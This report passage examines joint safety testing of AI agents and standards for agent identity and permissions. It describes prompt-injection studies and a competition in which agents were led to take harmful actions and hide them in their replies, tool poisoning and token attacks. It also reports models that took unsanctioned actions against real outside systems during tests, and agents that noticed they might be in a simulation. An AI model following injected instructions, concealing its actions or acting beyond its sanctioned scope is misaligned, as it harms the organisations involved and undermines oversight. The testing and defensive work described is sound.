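In joint testing, the developer can give outside testers access that ordinary customers lack. Customers use a product whose safeguards may block a dangerous request before anyone learns how the underlying model would have responded. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for a test of its safeguards against biological misuse, the company gave UK AISI versions of the models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. Testers with this access can find more faults in the same time, but because real attackers lack it, the testers' success rate overstates how easily an attacker could succeed.

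Governments know more than most companies about who is attacking and what they want. The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It can test models in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Someone who tracks foreign hackers can therefore help choose what to test without publishing the intelligence behind the choice.

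Outside researchers widen the range of attacks tested, because people with different habits try different things. Deployers can supply realistic tasks. For example, only the hospital using an agent knows how its clerks word their instructions, which suppliers' pages the agent reads, and whether staff switch off the approval check when it freezes. Deployers have so far taken the smallest part in joint testing, which limits what they can learn from the results.

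### The 11% and 81% in CAISI's early study

In January 2025 the US centre, CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of prompt injection. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a free test kit from ETH Zurich in which agents work with simulated office files, travel bookings, workplace messages and bank accounts. In each scenario, the agent encounters hostile instructions while doing a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them. The agents ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models.

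Red-teamers from the US centre and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

Both figures measure the best available attack on one model in one simulated office, not how often criminals hijack agents. The model was the same in both measurements, so the whole difference came from the testers' effort. A hospital that had seen only the 11% figure would have badly misjudged its agent. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker would not need to know much about the hospital's systems.

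The testers also repeated the attacks, and the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder for an attacker than others, even with repeated attempts. CAISI recommends reporting the results for each task separately for this reason, and because sending a harmless email to a stranger matters much less than running a malicious program.

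As a result of this study, CAISI's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo, added more serious malicious tasks such as stealing a user's files in bulk, and published the improved version. They reported no fixes to Claude. Developers have since replaced the model several times, so the percentages are out of date, but testers have continued to write new attacks for each model.

### Repairs to ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's 2025 work with the two institutes has a better record of repairs. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and attacked it again after its release in July. It found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

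At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. The team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day.

This is good evidence for putting different specialists on one team. Conventional security testers might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and specialists in model behaviour might not have found them. OpenAI's control of both the model and the harness better explains the speed of the repair.

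UK AISI's tests ran from May until GPT-5's release in August, with meetings roughly every week. UK AISI tested for misuse rather than hijacking, looking for ways a user could get dangerous biological information out of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, enforcing its rules differently and retraining some of the programs that flag dangerous content. UK AISI then attacked the new version.

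By the end of testing, finding a general way around the safeguards took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and closed the account. This result is useful because it shows how hard an attacker would have to work.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success. UK AISI and CAISI both directed readers to OpenAI's account, so they presumably accept its main points. But OpenAI did not publish the attack success rate before and after the repairs, or say how serious each of the dozen or so weaknesses was. Publishing this information after the repairs would have helped other companies judge whether the same approach was worth the effort.

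### A public competition

A competition can bring in far more attackers than an institute can hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

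In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the participant wrote part of the material the agent would read. To win, participants had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. A successful attack on the hospital's agent would make it pay a criminal and then tell the clerk that the gloves are on their way.

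Participants beat every model at least once. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

These percentages depend on the mix of experts and beginners among the attackers. Participants could also see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind and warn against using them to measure security in deployment. The ranking of models is more informative because most of them faced a similar number of attackers, but developers have since released newer models.

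The competition also helps show whether attacks that work on one model also work on others, a question on which the article on the OECD's site found little evidence. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Developers of other models can therefore learn a lot from an attack that works on a strong one.

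However, the organisers give each developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while UK AISI and CAISI receive the full set. OpenAI, for example, would not automatically see the 44 attacks that beat Anthropic's model, although many of them would probably work on OpenAI's models too. Gray Swan withholds some attacks to keep the test useful, since a developer could train a model to recognise every known attack without making it more resistant to new ones. The two institutes could reduce this problem by privately warning a developer about any serious attack that also works on its models.

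Opening the contest to the public was worthwhile partly because a few people made a large difference. The researchers found that one participant had written a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and an institute with ten excellent testers might not have employed that person.

It is less clear what the competition helped to fix. Developers received the data to train their defences, but the researchers do not list resulting changes. Later, 16% of the collected attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google may have achieved this without help from the competition.

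Gray Swan has kept the competition going. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a separate three-week contest in which people attack the harnesses of real products. That contest tests something closer to what a hospital buys, but it doesn't cover the hospital's own permissions and approval rules.

### Nine partners compare their methods

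Government institutes have also tested agents together to find out how such tests should work. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on tests by Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led a study of fraud and leaked information, and UK AISI led one on cybersecurity.

The fraud and leakage study tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but either contained hidden hostile instructions or were easy to handle carelessly. One model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%.

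Not every "fail" in those numbers meant that the agent had done harm. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to use its tools, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in such a breakdown. A deployer would need separate figures for harmful actions and for incompetence.

The study also examined whether AI models can grade agents reliably. Two other models judged each record, as did people who spoke the language. One AI judge disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one case, the AI judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. This is a serious problem for large tests, because no team can read hundreds of thousands of records. People could check a random sample and publish how often they disagreed with the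 AI judge.

Some of the simulated tools were unrealistic. For example, an imitation of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, rejected a search format that the real site accepts. A few agents also wrote that they appeared to be in a simulation, so they might behave differently in real use. Deployers could help make the tests more realistic by supplying anonymised records of real tasks, but the participants were all public bodies.

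In the cybersecurity study, the institutes ran each task ten times. In one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, so a single run of each of those tasks would have left the result to luck. Uncertainty about the overall success rate stopped falling much after about five attempts, so future testers could stop there and spend the money saved on more tasks. The fraud and leakage results come from single runs, which is another reason to treat them cautiously.

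This exercise led to no repairs, and the published report does not name the models. The exercise's practical value depends on whether the institutes apply its lessons in later tests, particularly that they need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure.

### What 300 clean runs can show

If the hospital and its partners run the purchasing agent 300 times and it never pays the wrong account, the agent could still have a fairly rare fault. These runs alone therefore don't show that it is safe.

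If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The clean result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, but leaves any lower rate possible. If the hospitals using this agent together give it 10,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 100 failures a day.

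| Independent runs with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the upper limit, or zero. But lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs, which partners can reach more easily by pooling their tests. Ten partners that each complete 300 runs can claim the limit for 3,000, provided they all test the same version with the same settings. If each partner changes the agent's permissions, they are testing different agents and can't pool their results this way.

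The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the agent's real work. That may be roughly true for accidents, such as ordering the wrong size of gloves, but it is false for attacks, because an attacker chooses the page the agent reads and can keep changing it until the attack works.

For example, attackers in the Gray Swan competition succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 300 times would have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). The attacker could then reuse the successful text. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So the hospital might face a failure rate of 0.5% while a criminal is experimenting and 50% after the criminal finds an attack that works, and the criminal could use the same text against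 every hospital that uses the agent.

When attackers fail to compromise an agent in a test, the result is only as informative as the effort they put in. A useful report would include how many skilled people attacked the agent, for how long, with what access, and whether they could adapt their attacks to its responses. The hospital should also keep some protections that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as human approval for payments to new accounts.

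### When the test itself causes harm

Giving testers a model with fewer safeguards makes a test more informative but also makes an escape more dangerous. The Hugging Face breach began during one of OpenAI's tests. Anthropic later found three incidents in its own records that also began during tests, and in each one a model entered an outside organisation's systems.

All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

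Anthropic later confirmed a fourth incident and said that the same partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions falsely described a simulation with no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. A model that checked whether its target was real would have been safer, but the people who designed the tests had made it easier to mistake a real target for a simulated one.

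Sharing one specialist contractor spares each developer the expense of building a realistic network, and models are easier to compare when they take the same test. It also makes the contractor a common point of failure, so a fault in its tests can affect every developer that relies on them. Here, a single partner's tests exposed outside organisations to several models. If other developers used the same faulty environment, their models could escape in the same way. Other developers have also disclosed unauthorised actions during tests, but Anthropic's findings about Irregular do not show that those had the same cause.

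UK AISI had an incident of its own during a cybersecurity test that it ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off, took the other two. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity took place on 25–28 July, and the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

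UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity spanned several days, so better live monitoring might have caught it sooner. The runs began four days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Despite that public warning, another well-qualified tester still had agents acting on the open internet.

About one in 12 of UK AISI's runs went wrong, whereas Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. The two rates differ too much for either to be treated as a general rate for tests. The difference suggests that some combinations of model, task and environment are much more dangerous than others, and that testers should share details of those combinations quickly.

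Partners can reduce the danger by not relying on each other's assurances. The contractor and the developer could each block outside connections, so that a single mistake would not give the agent outside access. Before every test, someone could try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. A person with the authority to stop the test should watch it run, and the partners should agree beforehand who will contact any victims.

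Shared tests can also spread less dramatic mistakes. The bugs that CAISI repaired in AgentDojo could have distorted the results of anyone who used the original version. The international exercise also took tasks from AgentDojo and used CAISI's version of another set of cybersecurity tasks. Common materials make results easier to compare, but ten institutes can then make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other's results. Having at least one partner build its own version of a test would help catch such mistakes.

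### Who controls the testers?

Anyone who controls a tester's access, funding or right to publish can compromise its independence. Developers control CAISI's access to their models, and the US government controls its funding and its right to publish.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to act on what CAISI tells them.

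CAISI also has little money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Transformer's estimate for 2026 is higher, at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that amount. Both sources imply a UK budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

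The difference may affect results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The public therefore has more evidence of UK AISI's contribution, though some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

The White House has also restricted what CAISI publishes. In June, officials told it to take down the May announcement and to stop releasing its assessments of models while the government carried out an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. That order created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and gave the NSA a role in judging models. In November, AP reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

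CAISI continued to test models, so developers could still learn about weaknesses and repair them. Deployers lost more, because they cannot use an assessment that only the developer and a few officials may read. A hospital choosing between models could use, for instance, an evaluation CAISI had previously published, which found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading US ones.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret, especially those that explain how to attack a system. But CAISI could say which model it tested, what kinds of failure it looked for and whether the developer had repaired them, without describing any attack. The government has been just as reluctant to explain its rules for testing. In August it finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the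 government had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that officials later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

AP also reports, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political staff could change or soften the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but the centre has few defences against political pressure. The White House forced out one director in April after a few days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

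METR does not answer to the White House, but it depends on companies for access. Its inquiry at OpenAI covered a fixed list of questions and a period that ended on 13 July. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with wide-ranging access that includes records from before and after they occurred. This is an improvement because METR can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour as well as examine the cases Anthropic selected. However, Anthropic chose to invite METR, and another company could choose not to.

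### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators embedded in a developer could see more, because they would work there continuously instead of arriving after an incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

The METR agreement is only a partial step, because it provides for an investigation of four past incidents rather than a permanent presence. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the agents' messages that OpenAI staff saw in May, or asked who had checked that Irregular's environment was offline. In November, AP reported that both chief executives were promoting outside evaluation, while their companies could still limit the evaluators' access or do without them.

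The value of the pledges will depend on their terms. Evaluators who can choose which records to read will learn more than those who must ask for each one. They also need fixed-length appointments, so that a company can't remove them for an unwelcome finding, and the right to tell the public when it refuses them access. Evaluators who work in a company's office every day may come to sympathise with it, so it would help to rotate them and have someone other than the company pay them.

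Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing would have if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testers and company evaluators could do different jobs. Evaluators embedded in a company would see how it trains and uses its agents from day to day, including agents it never sells. A government institute can use classified knowledge of threats and try the same attack on several companies' models, which an evaluator inside one company usually cannot do.

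## Shared standards for agent identity, permissions and communication

A hospital can test its purchasing agent thoroughly before letting it buy anything, but a distributor that receives its order hasn't seen those tests. The distributor needs to know whether the agent acts for the hospital and whether the hospital has approved the purchase. Shared standards let the two organisations check this without first designing a private system together.

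### What an outsider can check

A protocol is a set of rules for messages between programs. The distributor can check whether a message follows the rules and, if the protocol supports digital signatures, whose key signed it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the message.

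A technical standard is a published specification precise enough to test products against. Many protocols are standards. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a program use someone's account without knowing their password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, published it in 2012. If the hospital's software passes a set of OAuth tests, the distributor knows the software follows the rules those tests cover, though the rules may have gaps.

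The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published the guidance *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in March 2026. The distributor can't tell from an order whether the hospital follows this advice, so it has to ask for evidence or take the hospital's word.

In a certification scheme, an independent body checks whether something meets fixed criteria. An outsider can check that a certificate is genuine but also needs to know what it covers. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, not how one of its agents behaves. In September 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation launched the first official certification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It is a $250 multiple-choice exam for people, according to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域”*. The hospital would learn from a pass that the distributor's engineer understands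 MCP, but would learn nothing about the distributor's agent.

### A hospital's agent orders from a distributor's agent

Suppose the distributor has its own agent for taking orders. The hospital's agent uses MCP to read the hospital's stock records. To communicate with the distributor's agent, it uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that different organisations may have built and run. An order could then go as follows:

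1. The hospital gives its agent a separate identity, so that it does not borrow a clerk's login, and records that the purchasing manager is responsible for it.
2. The hospital's harness fetches the distributor's agent card, a file describing what the distributor's agent offers and how to connect to it. The distributor has signed the card, so the harness can check that nobody has forged or altered it.
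3. The purchasing manager approves up to £5,000 of gloves. The hospital's identity system issues a signed statement that the agent acts for the hospital.
4. The agent sends this statement to the distributor's authorisation server, a program that decides who may use the distributor's systems. The server checks the statement and returns an access token, a piece of data that works as a temporary pass.
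5. The agent sends the order with the token. Ordinary software at the distributor checks the token before the order goes through, so persuasive wording from either agent makes no difference to the check.
6. Both organisations record the order under the same reference number.

| | Hospital's agent | Distributor's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it acts for | The hospital, whose identity system signed the statement | The distributor, which signed the agent card |
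| What it may do | Order gloves costing up to £5,000 in total | Quote prices and accept orders, according to the card |
| For how long | Ten minutes, until the token expires | Until the distributor replaces the card or the signing key expires |
| Who can revoke it | The hospital can disable the agent's identity; the distributor can cancel the token | The distributor can withdraw the card or cancel the key |
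| What log remains | The manager's approval, the order and the token's identifier | The result of each check, the token's identifier and the accepted order |

The hospital learns less about the distributor's agent than the distributor learns about the hospital's. The signature proves that the distributor published the card, but it doesn't prove that the agent will do only what the card describes. A2A doesn't cover what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation. If the distributor's agent passes the order to a courier's agent, the hospital may never find out.

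If the gloves never arrive, an investigator can use the shared reference number to follow the request from the agent's software, through a tool's server, to the systems behind it. The July 2026 version of MCP made this possible by fixing the names of the fields that carry the number (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The number helps only when an agent uses an approved route, so it would not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke in.

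Step 4 also depends on the distributor having already decided to trust the hospital's identity system, probably when it opened the hospital's account. Organisations that have never dealt with each other need another basis for trust. The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, ties each agent to a web domain that its operator controls. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, anyone can look up an agent's registration in a public log and check that nobody has revoked it. A distributor could then confirm that an agent belongs to the hospital's domain, but it would still have to decide what the agent may do and whether the hospital is likely to pay.

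### How tokens and signatures limit an agent

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, including a thief who copies it from a log. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, describes a remedy called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key, so the thief also needs the key. In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

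A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. A traditional scope might be "place orders", which would let the hospital's agent buy a scanner. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details such as the product and a spending limit. The distributor's software still has to enforce them, and it should apply the spending limit to the agent's total orders in case the agent splits a large order into smaller ones.

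The expiry time matters when the hospital wants to stop the agent. Suppose the hospital disables the agent at noon. If the distributor learns of this and cancels the agent's tokens, the agent loses access immediately. If the distributor checks only expiry times, a ten-minute token issued at 11:59 works until 12:09. Many early agents instead carry API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, and a stolen key might work for months.

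Signatures can also protect the tools an agent uses. The model reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it, so an attacker who changes the description can insert hostile instructions, which researchers call tool poisoning. If the publisher signs the tool and its description, the harness can reject an altered version. A signature identifies the publisher but does not make the tool safe, since a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful tool.

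Software that deals with many servers can also send credentials to the wrong one. The hospital's agent might use the distributor's ordering tool and a stranger's price-comparison tool, each with its own authorisation server. In a mix-up attack, the stranger tricks the agent's software into handing over a login code that the distributor's server issued. The July version of MCP requires the software to check which server issued each response, if the response includes that information. Servers can still leave it out, but the maintainers plan to require the software to reject responses without it in a future version.

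### The same order without common standards

Without these standards, the quickest solution is to give the agent a clerk's username and password, which NIST describes as a common practice. The distributor then sees an order from the clerk and has no reliable way to tell that a program placed it. The agent can do anything the clerk can. To stop it, the hospital has to change the password, which locks out the clerk too. If the agent orders 10,000 boxes of gloves, the log shows that the clerk ordered them.

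The distributor's existing defences may not help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that an industry group, the Better Identity Coalition, told NIST that most bot-detection systems are designed to block automation, not to recognise an agent with permission. Such a system could turn away the hospital's agent and admit a criminal's bot that imitates a person well. The hospital has a similar problem, because without a signed card its agent might send the order to a convincing copy of the distributor's website.

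A large hospital and its main distributor could build a private connection without a new standard, since hospitals and distributors have exchanged electronic orders for decades. But the work increases quickly with more organisations. If 50 hospitals each wanted to buy from the same 20 distributors, they would need 1,000 private connections (50 × 20), each with its own security review. With a common protocol, each organisation could build and review one connection, for a total of 70.

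### Who writes the rules

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, under the centre then called CAISI. The initiative has three strands (NIST, 2026). First, NIST holds meetings and writes voluntary guidelines to help industry develop standards, and it works to maintain US leadership on agents in international standards bodies. Second, it tries to remove barriers to compatible agent protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects. Third, it researches agent identity and develops security tests.

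The initiative promotes open protocols but also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Other countries may be more willing to adopt its technical ideas if the ideas come through bodies where those countries have a say.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence leads the work on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show companies how to apply existing standards to agents, leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later. The project would therefore help the hospital manage its own agent sooner than it would help with an order from an unfamiliar company's agent.

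The proposal drew more than 600 responses, which informed ten design principles that NIST published in October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should intervene when the stakes are higher. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

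The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation now hosts and oversees both MCP and A2A. By late October 2026, it had 305 members, including technology companies, banks and universities (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). NIST, which advises companies on how to use the protocols, has joined as an associate member.

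Other bodies maintain the underlying standards, including the IETF for OAuth and the OpenID Foundation for OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to confirm who is logging in. The FIDO Alliance, known for its work on replacing passwords, is studying how to link a consumer to an agent. ISO and the IEC, which bring together national standards bodies, publish broader standards for managing AI. Help Net Security's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence partner on new AI security guidance* reported in January that the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, had announced practical guides for securing agents and MCP. Its two partners, Astrix and Cequence, sell related security products.

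### Published standards and drafts

As of early December 2026, the main documents had reached different stages:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program limited access to an account | Published IETF standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | Updates OAuth; MCP follows it | IETF draft |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Connects agents to tools and data | Published by the MCP project |
| A2A 1.0 | Connects agents to each other | Published by the A2A project in March 2026 |
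| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets one organisation's identity system vouch for an agent elsewhere | Emerging specification |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry details of permission along a chain of programs or agents | Emerging specification |
| Agent Name Service | Links an agent to a web domain | Published by the project; its IETF drafts have no formal standing |
| NIST token guidelines | Advise on protecting tokens | Final guidance |
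| NIST design tenets | Set goals for agent identity systems | Guidance, in a blog post |
| NIST practice guide on agent identity | Will give worked examples | Planned |

The most settled documents cover access to one organisation's systems, while several that would help agents work across organisations are still in development. In the glove order, for instance, the hospital's signed statement would probably use the Identity Assertion grant. If the distributor's agent brought in a courier's agent, Transaction Tokens could help ensure the courier received less authority than the distributor, such as permission to see the delivery address but not change the order.

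A published specification may also leave important choices to its users. A2A 1.0 added signed agent cards, but a hospital benefits only if the distributor signs its card and the hospital's harness checks the signature.

### Adoption, and the flaws researchers have found

MCP has spread quickly. ITmedia reports nearly 500 million monthly downloads of its main software kits. ChatGPT users called MCP tools 98 times as often in August 2026 as in January. The calls are better evidence of real use than the downloads, because automated systems may download the same kit many times. But the ratio does not show how many calls there were, and ITmedia was reporting on an announcement by the foundation that promotes MCP.

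There is less evidence about A2A. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting it after its first year, and the Agentic AI Foundation says companies use it in finance and supply chains, among other fields. Neither the number of supporters nor the list of industries shows how many orders agents place with each other.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou et al., 2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet, 40.55% of which offered tools without checking who was using them. Some of these servers may have been harmless, since a tool that looks up public train times needs no login, but offering an ordering tool without one would be a serious mistake.

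Servers with a login also had flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. About 97% of the servers had flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with a server that has no record of it. This makes it easy for unknown programs to connect, but the server must decide how far to trust the information they provide about themselves.

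The 119 servers were those the researchers could test, so they may not represent all servers. The count also doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do with each flaw. The study came out in May, two months before the MCP revision that tightened the rules for registration and login. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since, so we don't know how much the new rules have helped. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) covers more than logins. It tests how live servers behave across ten categories of weakness and reports flaws to the people who can fix them.

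### Could one flaw reach everyone?

A flaw in a common protocol could expose every hospital and distributor that uses it. How many systems a flaw affects depends on where it is. A wrong setting affects one server, a bug in a popular software kit affects every server built with that kit, and a flaw in the specification can affect every product that implements it correctly.

Zhou and colleagues' results partly support this objection. About 115 servers, 97% of those tested, had trouble with the same feature, probably because of a common cause such as shared code, copied examples or unclear rules. However, MCP did not create every weakness its users face. *Exposed by Design* notes that researchers had documented prompt injection and programs misusing their authority in tool-using agents before MCP existed.

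An attacker would have to study 1,000 private connections one at a time, but security researchers would be unlikely to examine most of them. A widely used protocol gets more scrutiny, and its maintainers can fix a mistake once for everybody. Users still have to install the fix, though, and many will not do so promptly. Thousands of Flowise users, for example, left a severe flaw unpatched for months.

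Common standards are probably safer for organisations that lack the resources to check private connections properly, though a single serious flaw does more damage when many organisations share the same standard. Users can limit that damage by keeping some protections outside the protocol. The distributor could require a phone call before it opens an account for a new customer, even if its software supports automatic registration. The hospital's bank could hold payments to new accounts. An attacker could not then steal the money through a flaw in MCP or A2A alone.

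### Too late, or too favourable to large companies?

Standards for agents have come after deployment. NIST proposed its identity project 15 months after MCP's release and published the project's design tenets eight months after that. It has not yet published the practice guide. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing. The Cybersecurity Coalition, another industry group that commented, warned that it will be hard for rules that rarely change to keep up with agents.

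But many of the necessary parts are old. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the July changes to login rules apply practices that OAuth users have known for years. NIST says that organisations can already issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens. The lack of a practice guide therefore doesn't justify a hospital giving its agent a clerk's password today. The complaint about lateness is fairer for connections between parties with no existing relationship, where some of the specifications are still drafts.

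Moving faster also creates work for developers, who had to change working products when the July version of MCP broke compatibility with earlier software. The maintainers have since promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This helps small suppliers plan their work, but it could also keep badly designed features in use for longer. New proposals must also come with a test before they become final, which makes it easier to check whether software follows them.

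Critics also complain that large companies will write standards that suit themselves. These companies can pay engineers to attend meetings, which a rural hospital probably can't afford to do. A2A's founding organisations included AWS, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of which sell products for building agents. When the Agent Name Service began at the Linux Foundation, people from GoDaddy held three of its five steering seats. GoDaddy sells web domains and could gain if every agent needs one.

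The project's charter will limit this influence by requiring an election within 12 months, after which no company can hold half or more of the seats. Open protocols can also help small firms compete, because a distributor that supports A2A could take orders from any hospital that uses it, without paying to join a dominant company's private marketplace. The complaint is still partly right, since free access to a specification does not give them influence over it. Reserving seats for hospitals, small suppliers and other deployers would give them more of a say, especially if the foundation paid their costs.

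### When an authorised agent behaves badly

The glove order can pass every check and still be a bad purchase. An agent with a valid identity, the manager's approval and a token for £5,000 of gloves could spend the full amount on a size that nobody at the hospital wears. The distributor would have no reason to reject the order. The log would record which agent placed it and who gave permission, which helps with a refund but does not prevent the mistake.

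An attacker can also work within the agent's permissions. Hidden text in the distributor's catalogue might cause the agent to choose the most expensive brand while staying under the limit. CAISI's tests showed how often determined attackers could make an agent follow hostile instructions, and a valid token would not have lowered that rate.

An agent with a valid identity could still exceed its permissions and cause a control incident. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access.

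Short-lived tokens limit a loss only if something limits their renewal. The July version of MCP explains how software can obtain refresh tokens, which renew its access during long tasks without asking a person again. Suppose the hospital's agent could get a new token every ten minutes, each allowing it to spend £5,000. It could then use 144 tokens in a day and spend up to £720,000. A daily limit in the hospital's purchasing system would prevent this, because it would apply regardless of how many tokens the agent received.

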